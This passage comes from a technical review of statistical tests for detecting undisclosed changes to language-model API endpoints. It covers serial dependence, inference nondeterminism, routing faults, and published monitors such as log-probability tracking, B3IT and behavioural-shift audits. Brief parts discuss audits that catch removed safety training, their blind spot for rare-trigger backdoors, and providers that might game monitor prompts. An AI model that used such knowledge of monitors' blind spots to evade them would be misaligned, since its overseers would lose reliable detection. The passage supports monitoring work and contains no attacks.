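where $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between observations $k$ steps apart. A common estimator, due to Newey and West, gives the longer lags less and less weight and stops at a chosen lag. For the series above it would average about 2.3 times $\sigma^2$ if it stopped at lag 5 and 2.8 times if it stopped at lag 20, though estimates that use more lags are also noisier. In several dimensions, the long-run covariance matrix takes the place of the ordinary one. The null distribution of the squared difference of means, for example, is still a weighted sum of squared normals, but the weights are now the eigenvalues of the long-run matrix.

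Block methods and long-run variance estimates both require the correlation to fade quickly and the series to be otherwise stationary. Their usual guarantees hold only in the limit of a long series. Song says that the simulation does not establish exact validity for any block length.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If an endpoint alternates strictly between two servers, every window contains the same number of replies from each, and the difference between the servers cancels out of the comparison. Shuffling breaks that balance, so if a fifth of the variance among replies comes from the difference between servers, the shuffled threshold is about 12% too high. The false alarm rate then drops below 3%, and small changes become harder to detect.

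### Conversations and agents

Messages in a conversation depend on each other because the model reads the earlier turns before it writes the next one. In Claude Code it also reads its own earlier reasoning, which, Anthropic explains, lets it see why it made its previous edits. If any two messages from the same conversation have correlation $r$, and each conversation has $m$ messages, the variance of the overall mean grows by the factor

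$$1+(m-1)r.$$

For 40 conversations of 20 messages with $r=0.3$, the factor is 6.7, so the 800 messages are equivalent to about 119 independent ones. If a tester collected 800 such messages in March and again in June, then compared the means with a permutation test that shuffled individual messages, the test would falsely indicate a change in an unchanged model about 45% of the time.

Making conversations longer adds little information. A conversation of any length is equivalent to at most $1/r$ independent messages, about 3.3 here, so 40 conversations are equivalent to at most 133. Eight hundred conversations of one message each would provide 800 independent messages.

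The remedy is to shuffle whole conversations, keeping each one's messages together when the labels change. The tester can still compute energy distance or soft rank energy from all the messages. The test is exact if whole conversations are exchangeable, even if they differ in length. A p-value below 5% requires at least four conversations a month. Song points out that, for patients with repeated measurements, shuffling whole records can reveal a change between earlier and later patients, but not one partway through each record. A tester who suspects that a model deteriorates late in long conversations therefore needs a different comparison.

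Sequential monitors have the same weakness. The bet that multiplies the balance by 5 for each refusal and by 0.918 for each answer is fair if every reply has a 2% chance of being a refusal, whatever came before. But suppose the overall rate is 2% and a model that has just refused also refuses the follow-up half the time. After a refusal, the next reply then multiplies the balance by $0.5\times5+0.5\times0.918=2.96$ on average, and two refusals in a row raise a balance of one euro to 25, past the alarm threshold of 20. Counting each conversation once would restore the guarantee.

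When an agent keeps notes between runs, each run depends on the ones before it. A month of runs that share a growing memory may amount to a single independent observation. If the agent's behaviour drifts, the outputs alone do not show whether the model or the notes changed. Starting every run from the same saved copy of the memory separates these two causes, but the monitor then collects no data on how behaviour changes as the memory fills up.

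Short, fresh prompts avoid all this dependence, but they can miss real faults. In spring 2026, a Claude Code bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, and from then on it discarded earlier reasoning on every turn. A monitor that opened a new session for each prompt would not have triggered the bug, even if it ran inside Claude Code.

### Ranks and smoothing keep the dependence

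The exact null distribution of rank energy holds only if the observations are exchangeable. Replacing observations with ranks changes their values but not their order in time, so the dependence between them remains.

Two normal variables with correlation $c$ have ranks with correlation $\frac6\pi\arcsin(c/2)$. In a Gaussian AR(1) series with lag-one correlation $r=0.5$, neighbouring ranks therefore have correlation 0.48, and ranks two steps apart 0.24. Over all lags, these correlations multiply the variance of the rank sum by 2.92, slightly less than the factor of 3 for the raw mean. A rank test at the 5% level would reject an unchanged series about 25% of the time, compared with 26% for a test on the raw mean.

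Entropic smoothing does no better at any $\varepsilon$, because the transport problem does not use the times at which the observations arrived. At large $\varepsilon$, soft ranks are a shrunken copy of the data, with exactly the same correlations. The Sinkhorn divergence with squared cost tends to the squared difference of the means, and serial correlation of 0.5 in every coordinate triples the average of that squared difference under the null hypothesis. The high-dimensional rank scan of Zhao and Feng has the same limitation, since it assumes that the observations are independent over time.

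A universal threshold may even add to the risk, since it spares the tester from shuffling and so from asking which units are exchangeable.

### Temperature zero and shared servers

The same prompt can produce different text even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at this setting to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different replies. The most common reply appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time. A monitor that checked for identical text would have reported a change almost constantly.

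The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the fastest order of addition depends on the batch size. The same request therefore gets slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, other requests may join or leave the batch between tokens, so a long reply can pass through many different batches.

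Caches have a similar effect. Servers store the results of processing the start of a prompt for reuse, and the order of addition can depend on how much of the prompt was already cached. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes varying output at temperature zero in SGLang, an open-source serving program, to changing batches and this kind of cache.

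Thinking Machines replaced the routines involved with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. On a smaller model, the change increased the time to serve 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. The change has to be made on the server, so testers who host the model can make it but outside monitors cannot.

The effect of this variation depends on what the monitor records. If rounding moves one token's score by a small amount $\delta$, its probability $p$ at temperature 1 moves by about $p(1-p)\delta$. This is $0.25\delta$ at $p=0.5$, but only $0.01\delta$ at $p=0.01$. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of GPU and with several batch sizes, and found this pattern, with significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near 0 or 1. Prompts on which two tokens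 nearly tie are therefore the most sensitive to changes in load as well as to updates. At temperature zero, a tiny shift on such a prompt can change the answer.

In the Feynman test, all the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A record of first tokens would have shown no variation, while an embedding of the whole reply would have reflected every later difference.

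Shared batches also make replies depend on each other. Ten copies of a prompt in one batch at temperature zero may get the same scores and so give ten identical replies, which count as one observation. At temperature 1, each reply has its own random draw, and the shared conditions matter much less. Suppose a token's probability varies with load, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Two replies under the same load then have a correlation of $0.01^2/0.25=0.0004$. This raises the variance of the mean by less than 1% for 20 such replies, but by about a third for 800, which would push the false alarm rate from 5% to about 9%.

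Log probabilities contain no sampling noise that could hide these effects. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and saw its log probabilities fluctuate around stable averages. To reproduce these fluctuations when testing their method on local models, they batched 16 test prompts with 48 randomly chosen user messages. Every batch held 64 requests, so their baseline may understate the variation on a live endpoint, where the batch size also changes.

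### Busy hours and changing traffic

Some researchers suspect that load has larger effects, for example because a provider might switch to a quantised model when demand is high. To look for cycles in performance, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no overall trend but attributed 20% of the variance in the ten-reply averages to daily and weekly rhythms.

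The reported figures give little support to the claimed cycle. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent replies would have a variance of $0.260^2/10=0.0068$. The table of peaks implies a variance of about 0.0069. A real cycle of the reported size would have raised the variance to about 0.0080, well outside the margin of error of roughly 5%. Of the roughly 87 frequencies tested, six were significant at the 5% level, and about four would be expected by chance.

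Daily benchmark scores call for the same caution. *GardenBench* (2026) tracked many models in the second half of August 2026 and found that scores changed enough from day to day to alter the rankings, especially for two DeepSeek V4 models. It interprets these fluctuations as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release. But scores can also vary by chance. A model with a constant 70% probability of answering each of 100 questions correctly would score between 61% and 79% on most days. Providers also dispute that quality depends on demand. Anthropic has said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025), and according to InfoQ, heavy load caused none of the three faults of summer 2025.

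There is much better evidence for cycles in what users ask, and these affect any monitor that tests live traffic. In the earlier example, extra medical questions raised an endpoint's refusal rate from 3.8% to 7.4%. If that happened every weekend, about 640 messages in each window would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. A detector with two-day windows would report a change every weekend. Because the distributions really do differ, more data would only strengthen the evidence of a change, and no correction for chance would help.

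A shift in traffic can also cancel a change in the model. Suppose medical questions rose from 10% to 30% of traffic while an update cut the refusal rate on them from 20% to 8%. If the refusal rate on all other questions stayed at 2%, the overall rate would stay at 3.8%.

Fixed prompts remove this problem. A tester who has only live traffic can group similar questions, such as coding questions asked on Mondays, and compare and shuffle only within each group. This assumes that the questions within a group stay similar from week to week.

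### Several versions behind one address

During a gradual release, an endpoint serves the old and the new version of a model side by side. If it sends each request to the new version independently with probability $w$, the replies are independent draws from the mixture

$$(1-w)P+wQ.$$

A permutation test remains valid, but "no change" now means that both versions and the value of $w$ stay the same.

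The routing fault at Anthropic in August 2025 shows how $w$ can change. According to the company's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong kind of server from 5 August. A load-balancing change on 29 August raised this to 16% two days later. Because energy distance is proportional to the square of the change in $w$, the first step, from 0 to 0.8%, would have taken about 360 times as many replies to detect as the second.

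The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose a monitor collects all of its March replies in one session and all of its June replies in another, each session stays on one server, and 16% of sessions go to the wrong kind of server. The two sessions land on different kinds of server 27% of the time, and the test then reports a change even though the routing is the same. They both land on correct servers 71% of the time, and the monitor then misses the fault. Opening a new session for every request, ideally from several accounts and regions, would bring the sample closer to the true mixture. The misrouting rate also depends on the region and reseller. At most 0.18% of the Sonnet 4 requests sent through Amazon's Bedrock service were misrouted.

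OpenAI's API returns a code called a system fingerprint, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) says helps track unannounced updates. A tester who records this code can separately track each configuration's share of replies and its behaviour. This works only if the provider changes the code whenever it changes the system.

The usual model of a single change point does not fit when several changes overlap. The three faults in Claude Code lasted from 4 March to 7 April, from 26 March to 10 April and from 16 to 20 April 2026, so a scan of all sessions together would have had no single change date to find. Each fault affected different sessions or models, and Anthropic reports that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation that was hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

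### A baseline that spans ordinary conditions

A tester who wants to detect only updates needs a baseline that includes ordinary fluctuations, such as changes in load. Two samples, each collected over a few minutes, cannot provide one. Leshin and colleagues typically collect the 800 replies for one snapshot of an endpoint within ten minutes and compare it with an earlier snapshot. Shuffling replies within each prompt removes the differences between prompts, but it still assumes that a reply in one snapshot could equally well have come from the other. If load or routing differed between the snapshots, the test can correctly reject that assumption even when there was no update. They acknowledge that such variation blurs the line between a change and an endpoint that is "always somewhat unstable", and it may be why one endpoint they monitored set off alarms almost constantly.

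Spreading the requests over several days yields more information without requiring more requests. Suppose replies from the same day have a correlation of only 0.01 because they share that day's conditions. Then 800 replies from one day carry about as much information as 89 independent ones, while 800 spread evenly over fourteen days carry as much as about 510. Within each day, the monitor should send its fixed prompts in a new random order. Otherwise one prompt might always arrive when the server is quiet, or just after another prompt has filled the cache, and a change in the schedule would look like a change in the replies to that prompt.

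The tester can then shuffle whole days, just as with whole conversations. With two weeks of data on each side of a suspected change, the tester can also allow for a weekly cycle by shuffling Mondays only with Mondays, Tuesdays only with Tuesdays and so on. This still leaves $6^7$, or about 280,000, possible arrangements. The method assumes that the days are independent apart from the cycle and that there is no slow background trend. Once day-to-day variation dominates, detecting a smaller change requires more days, however many replies are collected each day.

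Chauvin and colleagues take a rougher approach on live endpoints. They report a change only when the distance between two neighbouring 24-hour windows is above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule tolerates endpoints that are always noisy, but misses moderate changes on them. The recent average covers 100 hourly values, or just over four days, so it may not include a weekend. The rule also does not imply a particular false alarm rate. A stationary statistic with unusually heavy tails could be 12 standard deviations above its true mean as often as once in 145 hours, while a normally distributed one would practically never be that high.

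### When only the dependence changes

Sometimes an update changes the dependence between outputs. Song gives an AR(1) example in which the coefficient changes and the noise is rescaled so that each observation has a standard normal distribution both before and after. Only the correlation between neighbouring observations differs, so a test that compares the distributions of single observations cannot detect the change, whether it uses energy distance, ranks or the Sinkhorn divergence.

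A model could change in the same way. Suppose that each test conversation contains two borderline requests, and that in March the model refuses each with probability 10%, independently. In June it refuses both with probability 10% and otherwise refuses neither. The refusal rate for each request is still 10%, but the share of conversations with two refusals has risen from 1% to 10%. This matters to users because once the model has refused one request, rephrasing or moving on will not help.

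Treating each conversation as one observation reveals the change. Counting the conversations in which both replies are refusals is enough to detect it 80% of the time with about 100 conversations a month. For richer records, the tester can join the embeddings of the two replies into one vector per conversation and compare these vectors using energy distance or the Sinkhorn divergence, shuffling whole conversations as before.

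For a continuous series without natural units, the equivalent is to compare pairs $(X_{t-1},X_t)$. Neighbouring pairs share an observation, so they are dependent even if the original series is not, and the threshold has to allow for that. The pairs also reveal only changes at the chosen distance in time. Song describes McGonigle and Cho's NP-MOJO procedure, which compares observations at several distances but can still miss a change at a distance the tester left out.

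## How well do existing monitors detect changes in language models?

Most monitors that researchers have run on language models use simple statistics, such as a difference between averages or a count of matching tokens. Their results are still relevant to the transport tests because they come from real language model outputs, whereas nearly all the evidence on the power of Sinkhorn and rank tests comes from simulations, motion sensors and images.

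### Comparing whole replies

Model equality testing computes an MMD between whole replies, prompt by prompt. To measure its power, Gao and colleagues had five Llama and Mistral models continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens per reply. They then altered the models by quantising them or adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. With ten replies per prompt from both the original and altered versions, the median power was 77.4% at a 5% false alarm rate. Power was much lower for the mildest alteration, which stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 32.

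They also ran four other statistics on the same replies. Their own kernel, which counts the positions where two replies have the same token, needed the fewest replies, although it can miss changes that some of the others would eventually detect. For example, a kernel that counts only identical replies can detect any change given enough data, but it finds few matches among long replies. A guarantee that a test will eventually detect every difference is therefore a poor guide to its power in small samples, and the same caution applies to the theorems about the Sinkhorn divergence.

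Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. The test caught every swap except some within the Llama family, such as the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which it told apart 75% of the time.

In summer 2024 the team compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. Providers commonly serve such weights at either 32 or 16 bits, so an endpoint failed only if its replies differed from both versions. Eleven failed, and some of those were about as far from Meta's weights as a different company's model would have been. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, even though the company had disclosed that it used quantisation, so a pass does not prove that the weights are intact. (One of the three authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

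A tester who has a copy of the weights can also use ranks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each reply from the endpoint among the local copy's replies to the same prompt. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the null distribution is known in advance, as with ranks on a line. For a fixed number of queries, this test outperformed both MMD and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in all the settings tried. It suits open-weight models, because outsiders have no local copy of closed models such as GPT or Claude.

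### Smaller changes and cheaper signals

Many real updates are subtler than a swap or a coarse quantisation. Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change each method can detect. It produces 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for between 1 and 512 steps, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants.

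Their own method, log-probability tracking, sends the single letter "x" and records the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Let $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ be the average log probability of token $i$ in the two samples, and let $V$ be the set of tokens that appear in either. The statistic is

$$S=\frac1{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\bigl|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\bigr| ,$$

and its threshold comes from shuffling. Chauvin and colleagues compared it with model equality testing and with a small benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, scored question by question so that gains and losses could not cancel. Every method got ten replies per prompt from each side.

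The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that the statistic is higher for an altered model than for a second sample from the original, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
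| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and cover one reply to each prompt per hour, so collecting ten replies to each prompt takes ten hours. The intervals for the first two methods overlap widely. Log-probability tracking is far cheaper than the algebra questions, but the overall scores do not show that it is more accurate.

A high AUC can correspond to modest power at a low false alarm rate. If the statistic were normally distributed with the same spread for altered and unaltered models, an AUC of 0.915 would correspond to a power of about 60% at a 5% false alarm rate, and 0.670 to about 15%. The average AUCs also depend on the mix of variants. For one of the models, a single step of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three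 methods detected such variants poorly.

The results for individual types of change are more informative. Log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when about a thousandth of the weights were deleted. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions required deleting a sixteenth of the weights, and model equality testing required deleting half. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Using prompts longer than "x" improved its AUC by only about 0.01, presumably because a change to the weights affects nearly every output a little.

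Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. For these, Chauvin and colleagues later developed B3IT, which uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the reply. At low temperature, the replies to these prompts are extremely sensitive to changes in the model. B3IT finds the prompts by sending many one-token inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference replies to each of five such prompts. Each later check uses only three replies per prompt.

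In its simplest form, the test reports a change whenever a token appears on one side but not the other. With so few replies, that rule would raise too many false alarms to be usable. When two tokens are equally likely, three replies all show the same token a quarter of the time, so an unchanged endpoint would fail on at least one of five prompts in 76% of checks. Chauvin and colleagues evaluated a version that instead averages the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between token frequencies) over the prompts.

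On an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks, at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best competing method that uses only text output, model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

Near ties were common. A search using 2,000 trial prompts found at least one near tie on 76% of 131 inexpensive OpenRouter endpoints. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints in the earlier survey provided log probabilities, though that survey did not select for price.

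However, a prompt that produces a near tie on one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to produce one on a different model (odds ratio 1.07). After a real change, B3IT may therefore have to search for new prompts before it can resume monitoring.

### Repeated checks and tolerated changes

Stability Monitor, the system of Leshin and colleagues, avoids that search by using the same prompts for every endpoint. It sends 800 requests and converts the first token of each reply to a vector with a fixed embedding. Every few hours it compares new replies with a baseline by summing the energy distances across prompts. It obtains a p-value by shuffling and accumulates the evidence with e-values. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system reports a change and takes the latest replies as its new baseline.

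The team hosted models locally and made five kinds of change without adjusting the monitor. The monitor detected four of them at the next hourly check: a switch from Qwen to Llama, an upgrade to a newer Qwen model, different inference software, and quantisation to 8 bits. The fifth, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

The delay arises because this reduction changes token probabilities only slightly. If two plausible first tokens have scores that differ by 1, it raises the likelier token's share from 80.7% to 84.1%. That is close to the largest shift any gap between the scores can produce, and an exact tie produces none. A test on that one prompt would need about 1,900 replies from each side for 80% power, more than twice as many as the monitor collects across all its prompts. Users might hardly notice such a change either.

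These trials produced no false alarms, but each began with only a few checks of an unchanged model, so the false-alarm rate over months remains largely unknown. The fixed baseline is also a concern, because multiplying e-values would count an unusual baseline as new evidence at every check. Leshin and colleagues cite general e-value methods but do not specify how they combine the values.

These tests ask whether anything has changed, and with enough data they will detect differences too small to matter. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let the user set a tolerance $\theta$. (They write it as ε, but it has nothing to do with regularisation.) Their audit sends the same prompt to the original model and the current one and scores both replies between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. It then bets that the scores differ.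 If the original model's reply scores $s$ and the current model's reply scores $s'$, the balance is multiplied by

$$\frac{1+\phi(s)-\phi(s')}{e^{\theta}} .$$

The function $\phi$ is a small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, whose values stay between −½ and ½. The distance between the two models is the largest average of $\phi(s)-\phi(s')$ that any allowed network can achieve. If that distance is at most $\theta$, the average factor is at most $(1+\theta)/e^\theta$, which never exceeds 1. The bet is then fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

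Richter and colleagues tested the strictest setting, $\theta=0$, on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models. They removed the models' safety training by further fine-tuning and saved ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts, the audit detected a change even in the Llama version closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the audit raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

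They then set the tolerance $\theta$ to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The audit still detected all five versions of Llama 3 they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, in every run of 4,000 prompts. As they raised the tolerance towards each version's actual distance, the detection rate fell, as it should.

A tolerance makes the test slower. Even $\theta=0.0038$ divides the balance by about 2,000 over 2,000 prompts, and the bets have to make up that loss before the test can raise an alarm. The delay hardly matters when the change is large. In a test of translation quality, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the size of the change caused by adding examples to the prompt. Replacing Llama 3 with a specialised multilingual model still triggered the alarm within 100 prompts in nearly every run.

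The paper acknowledges the audit's two main limits. The audit detects only changes in the behaviour it scores, and it is likely to miss a backdoor that activates only on rare inputs.

### Alarms on live endpoints

Alarms on live endpoints are hard to check because nobody outside the company knows when a change really happened. Chauvin and colleagues ran log-probability tracking every hour on 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, but none has been independently confirmed. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

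Some alarms need not concern users. For example, the text of the tokens returned by one endpoint changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

B3IT checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, but the endpoints and the alarm rule both differed from those in the earlier study, so the higher rate does not show that changes had become more frequent. Each alarm required the average distance to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Three replies drawn from a fixed two-way tie cannot produce a distance much above 0.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain the alarms. One alarm matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had begun redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter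 Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at the provider Parasail, which then confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. A month earlier, the system had monitored several providers' endpoints for Kimi K2, an open-weight model developed by Moonshot. DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm at almost every check, while Moonshot's own endpoint triggered none. This suggests that the instability came from how DeepInfra served the model.

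Log-probability tracking detected no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, where the average rate would have produced about six. One of these endpoints served a dated snapshot, GPT-4o of 6 August 2024, which the team tracked from June to December 2025. In spring 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent 11,600 identical requests to the same snapshot for *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. They recorded the system fingerprint for each request, which is OpenAI's code for the configuration that served it. They found 129 different codes, and the most common accounted for only 10.2% of requests.

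These findings would be compatible even if their dates were the same. The configurations may behave almost identically, or the endpoint may have rotated through them in constant proportions. A count of codes does not measure how far the outputs differ, so it does not establish Ristea and Mavroudis's conclusion that so much variation defeats methods that treat the output distribution as a stand-in for the model. The number of codes does show that a changed code is a poor signal of an update, and OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

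Ordinary differences in serving can still be large enough to affect a monitor's result. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, and compare how often it makes each choice. With five such prompts and 250 requests, costing less than five cents, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. For some models, however, it also rejected the same model after minor changes to the settings.

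One way to avoid false alarms is to set the threshold high enough to accept every legitimate way of serving a model. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this for the case in which a provider secretly answers one request in ten with a cheaper model. It simulates 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, which vary in temperature, system prompt, numerical precision and repetition penalty, and uses the highest threshold that any of them requires. At that threshold, with 200 requests, adapted versions of model equality testing and the rank-based uniformity test had no power to detect the substitution.

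*API-TAIL*'s own statistic did better because it scores each reply with a local copy of the advertised model. Let $s_t$ be the surprisal of token $t$, meaning minus the logarithm of its probability, and let $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ be the mean and variance of the surprisal under the model. The score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_t(s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}} .$$

The method first chooses one temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch as close as possible to zero on average, which absorbs most differences in settings. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. In the two set-ups where the other tests had no power, it detected 33% and 89% of substitutions, and its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 honest endpoints. However, it detected none of the 10% substitutions when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served with default settings on the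 developer's own platform.

### Where transport would fit

No published monitor appears to use the Sinkhorn divergence, rank energy or soft rank energy to compare successive versions of a language model. The closest method is in *SAHOO* (2026), which describes safeguards for models that repeatedly improve themselves. The method tracks the unregularised transport cost between embeddings of baseline and recent responses, alongside measures of drift in individual responses.

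Several existing monitors nonetheless already use special cases or close relatives of transport.

| Monitor | What it compares | Relation to transport |
|---|---|---|
| Stability Monitor | embedded first tokens | energy distance, twice the large-ε limit of the Sinkhorn divergence |
| Model equality testing | whole replies | MMD, twice the same limit when the cost is the number of differing positions |
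| B3IT | first tokens | unregularised transport when every move between tokens costs 1 |
| Behavioural shift audit | scores | the distance has the same form as $W_1$ |
| Log-probability tracking | log probabilities | gap between means, like the large-ε limit with squared cost |

The entry for model equality testing follows from its kernel, which counts the positions where two replies match. This count is the reply length minus the number of positions where they differ, and the reply length is a constant that cancels from the MMD. The entry for the behavioural shift audit follows from a standard theorem that $W_1$ is the largest difference between two distributions' averages of the same function, taken over all functions that never change faster than their input. The audit uses a limited class of neural networks in place of those functions.

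The Sinkhorn family would therefore mainly add the range of ε between these extremes. Values in that range could detect a change that model equality testing is known to miss, the switch from "red car" and "blue van" to "red van" and "blue car". With the number of differing positions as the cost, the Sinkhorn divergence for this change is 0.05 at ε = 10 and 0.43 at ε = 1, and it approaches 1 as ε shrinks. However, few real updates leave every token frequency unchanged, as this switch does, so it is unclear how much power a smaller ε would add in practice.

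When a monitor compares only first tokens, the choice between the energy distance and optimal transport often makes no difference. Take a prompt with only two possible first tokens, a distance $d$ apart, and let $p$ and $q$ be the frequency of one of them in March and in June. The energy distance is $2d(p-q)^2$ and the unregularised transport cost is $d|p-q|$. With equal numbers of replies from each month, shuffling keeps $p+q$ fixed, and the Sinkhorn divergence then also grows with $|p-q|$ at every ε. All three statistics therefore rank the shuffles in the same order and give the same p-value. They can disagree only if a prompt has three or more plausible first tokens, or if the monitor sums the statistic over several prompts. In a sum, the energy distance gives more weight to large changes in a few prompts, while the transport cost gives more weight to small changes in many.

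Whole replies offer more scope because their embeddings can change in correlation or shape while the average stays the same. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, the Sinkhorn divergence detected a new correlation far more often than energy distance did. But nobody has shown that updates to language models change embeddings similarly.

### Why richer data can beat a better statistic

Log-probability tracking compares only averages, yet it detects smaller changes than an MMD on 50-token replies. This is probably mainly because it measures the model's probabilities directly, whereas the MMD has to estimate their effects from randomly sampled replies.

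Detecting a change can take far fewer requests when the API reports token probabilities than when a monitor sees only sampled tokens. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51. A test on sampled tokens needs about 39,000 replies from each version of the model to detect this with 80% power. If the API reports the probability itself, and varying server load makes the reported value fluctuate independently between requests with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 16 requests to each version are enough. For a choice between two tokens, the token counts contain all the information about the probability in the sampled replies, so no other statistic computed from those replies could make up the difference.

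B3IT's advantage comes from choosing prompts on which a single sampled token is unusually informative, and *API-TAIL*'s comes from computing the missing probabilities with a local copy of the model. Both steps happen before the two-sample comparison.

Access to richer data can disappear, though. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes one-token requests there impossible. B3IT could not run on two open-weight OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock because the API hides the reasoning that precedes the answer. A provider could also recognise a prompt like "x" and keep an old model just to answer it, although Chauvin and colleagues point out that being caught doing this would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

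Sensitive methods also miss some changes. B3IT misses a change in the default temperature because it sets the temperature itself, and log-probability monitoring misses it when the API calculates log probabilities at temperature 1. Both methods would also miss a new behaviour that appears only in the third paragraph of a reply. To detect such changes, a monitor has to collect whole replies under the settings that users get, and the choice of statistic could then matter.

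### The missing comparison

The published comparisons do not show which statistic to use. Log-probability tracking and model equality testing differ in their data, prompts and number of tokens as well as in their statistics, so the gap between 0.915 and 0.670 does not show that a difference of means is better than an MMD. Gao and colleagues compared statistics on the same replies, but they did not test energy distance or any form of transport.

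Most of the material for a fair test already exists. To evaluate model equality testing, Chauvin and colleagues generated 10,000 replies to each of its 25 Wikipedia prompts from all 290 variants and the five original models. A researcher could embed a sample of these replies once, then compute energy distance, rank energy, soft rank energy and the Sinkhorn divergence at several values of ε on the same vectors. Repeating the original design of 1,000 comparisons per model, with ten replies on each side, would require cost matrices with about 2.2 billion entries in total, which one GPU could easily handle.

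The results should include power at a fixed false alarm rate as well as AUC, since someone who monitors an endpoint has to commit to a threshold. The researcher should choose ε using separate models or a rule fixed in advance, because picking the best value after seeing the results would give the Sinkhorn divergence an unfair advantage. TinyChange's variants all have altered weights, but many real changes involve system prompts, sampling settings or inference software, so the benchmark would need variants of those kinds too. It would also need several days of replies from an unchanged endpoint to show how each statistic responds to ordinary variation in load.

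The most informative comparison would be energy distance against the Sinkhorn divergence at a moderate ε. If both tests used the same replies, embeddings and shuffles, any difference in power would come from the statistic alone.

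## How would a transport-based monitor be run across an update, and what would an alarm mean?

Nobody has validated a transport-based monitor on successive versions of a language model, but a tester could build one from parts that researchers have tried separately. Leshin and colleagues sum an energy distance over fixed prompts and shuffle replies within each prompt. A transport version would replace the energy distance with the Sinkhorn divergence, and first tokens with embeddings of whole replies. If it sent each of 40 prompts 20 times before an update and 20 times after, it would collect 800 replies on each side, as many as their system collects for one snapshot.

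### Settings to fix in advance

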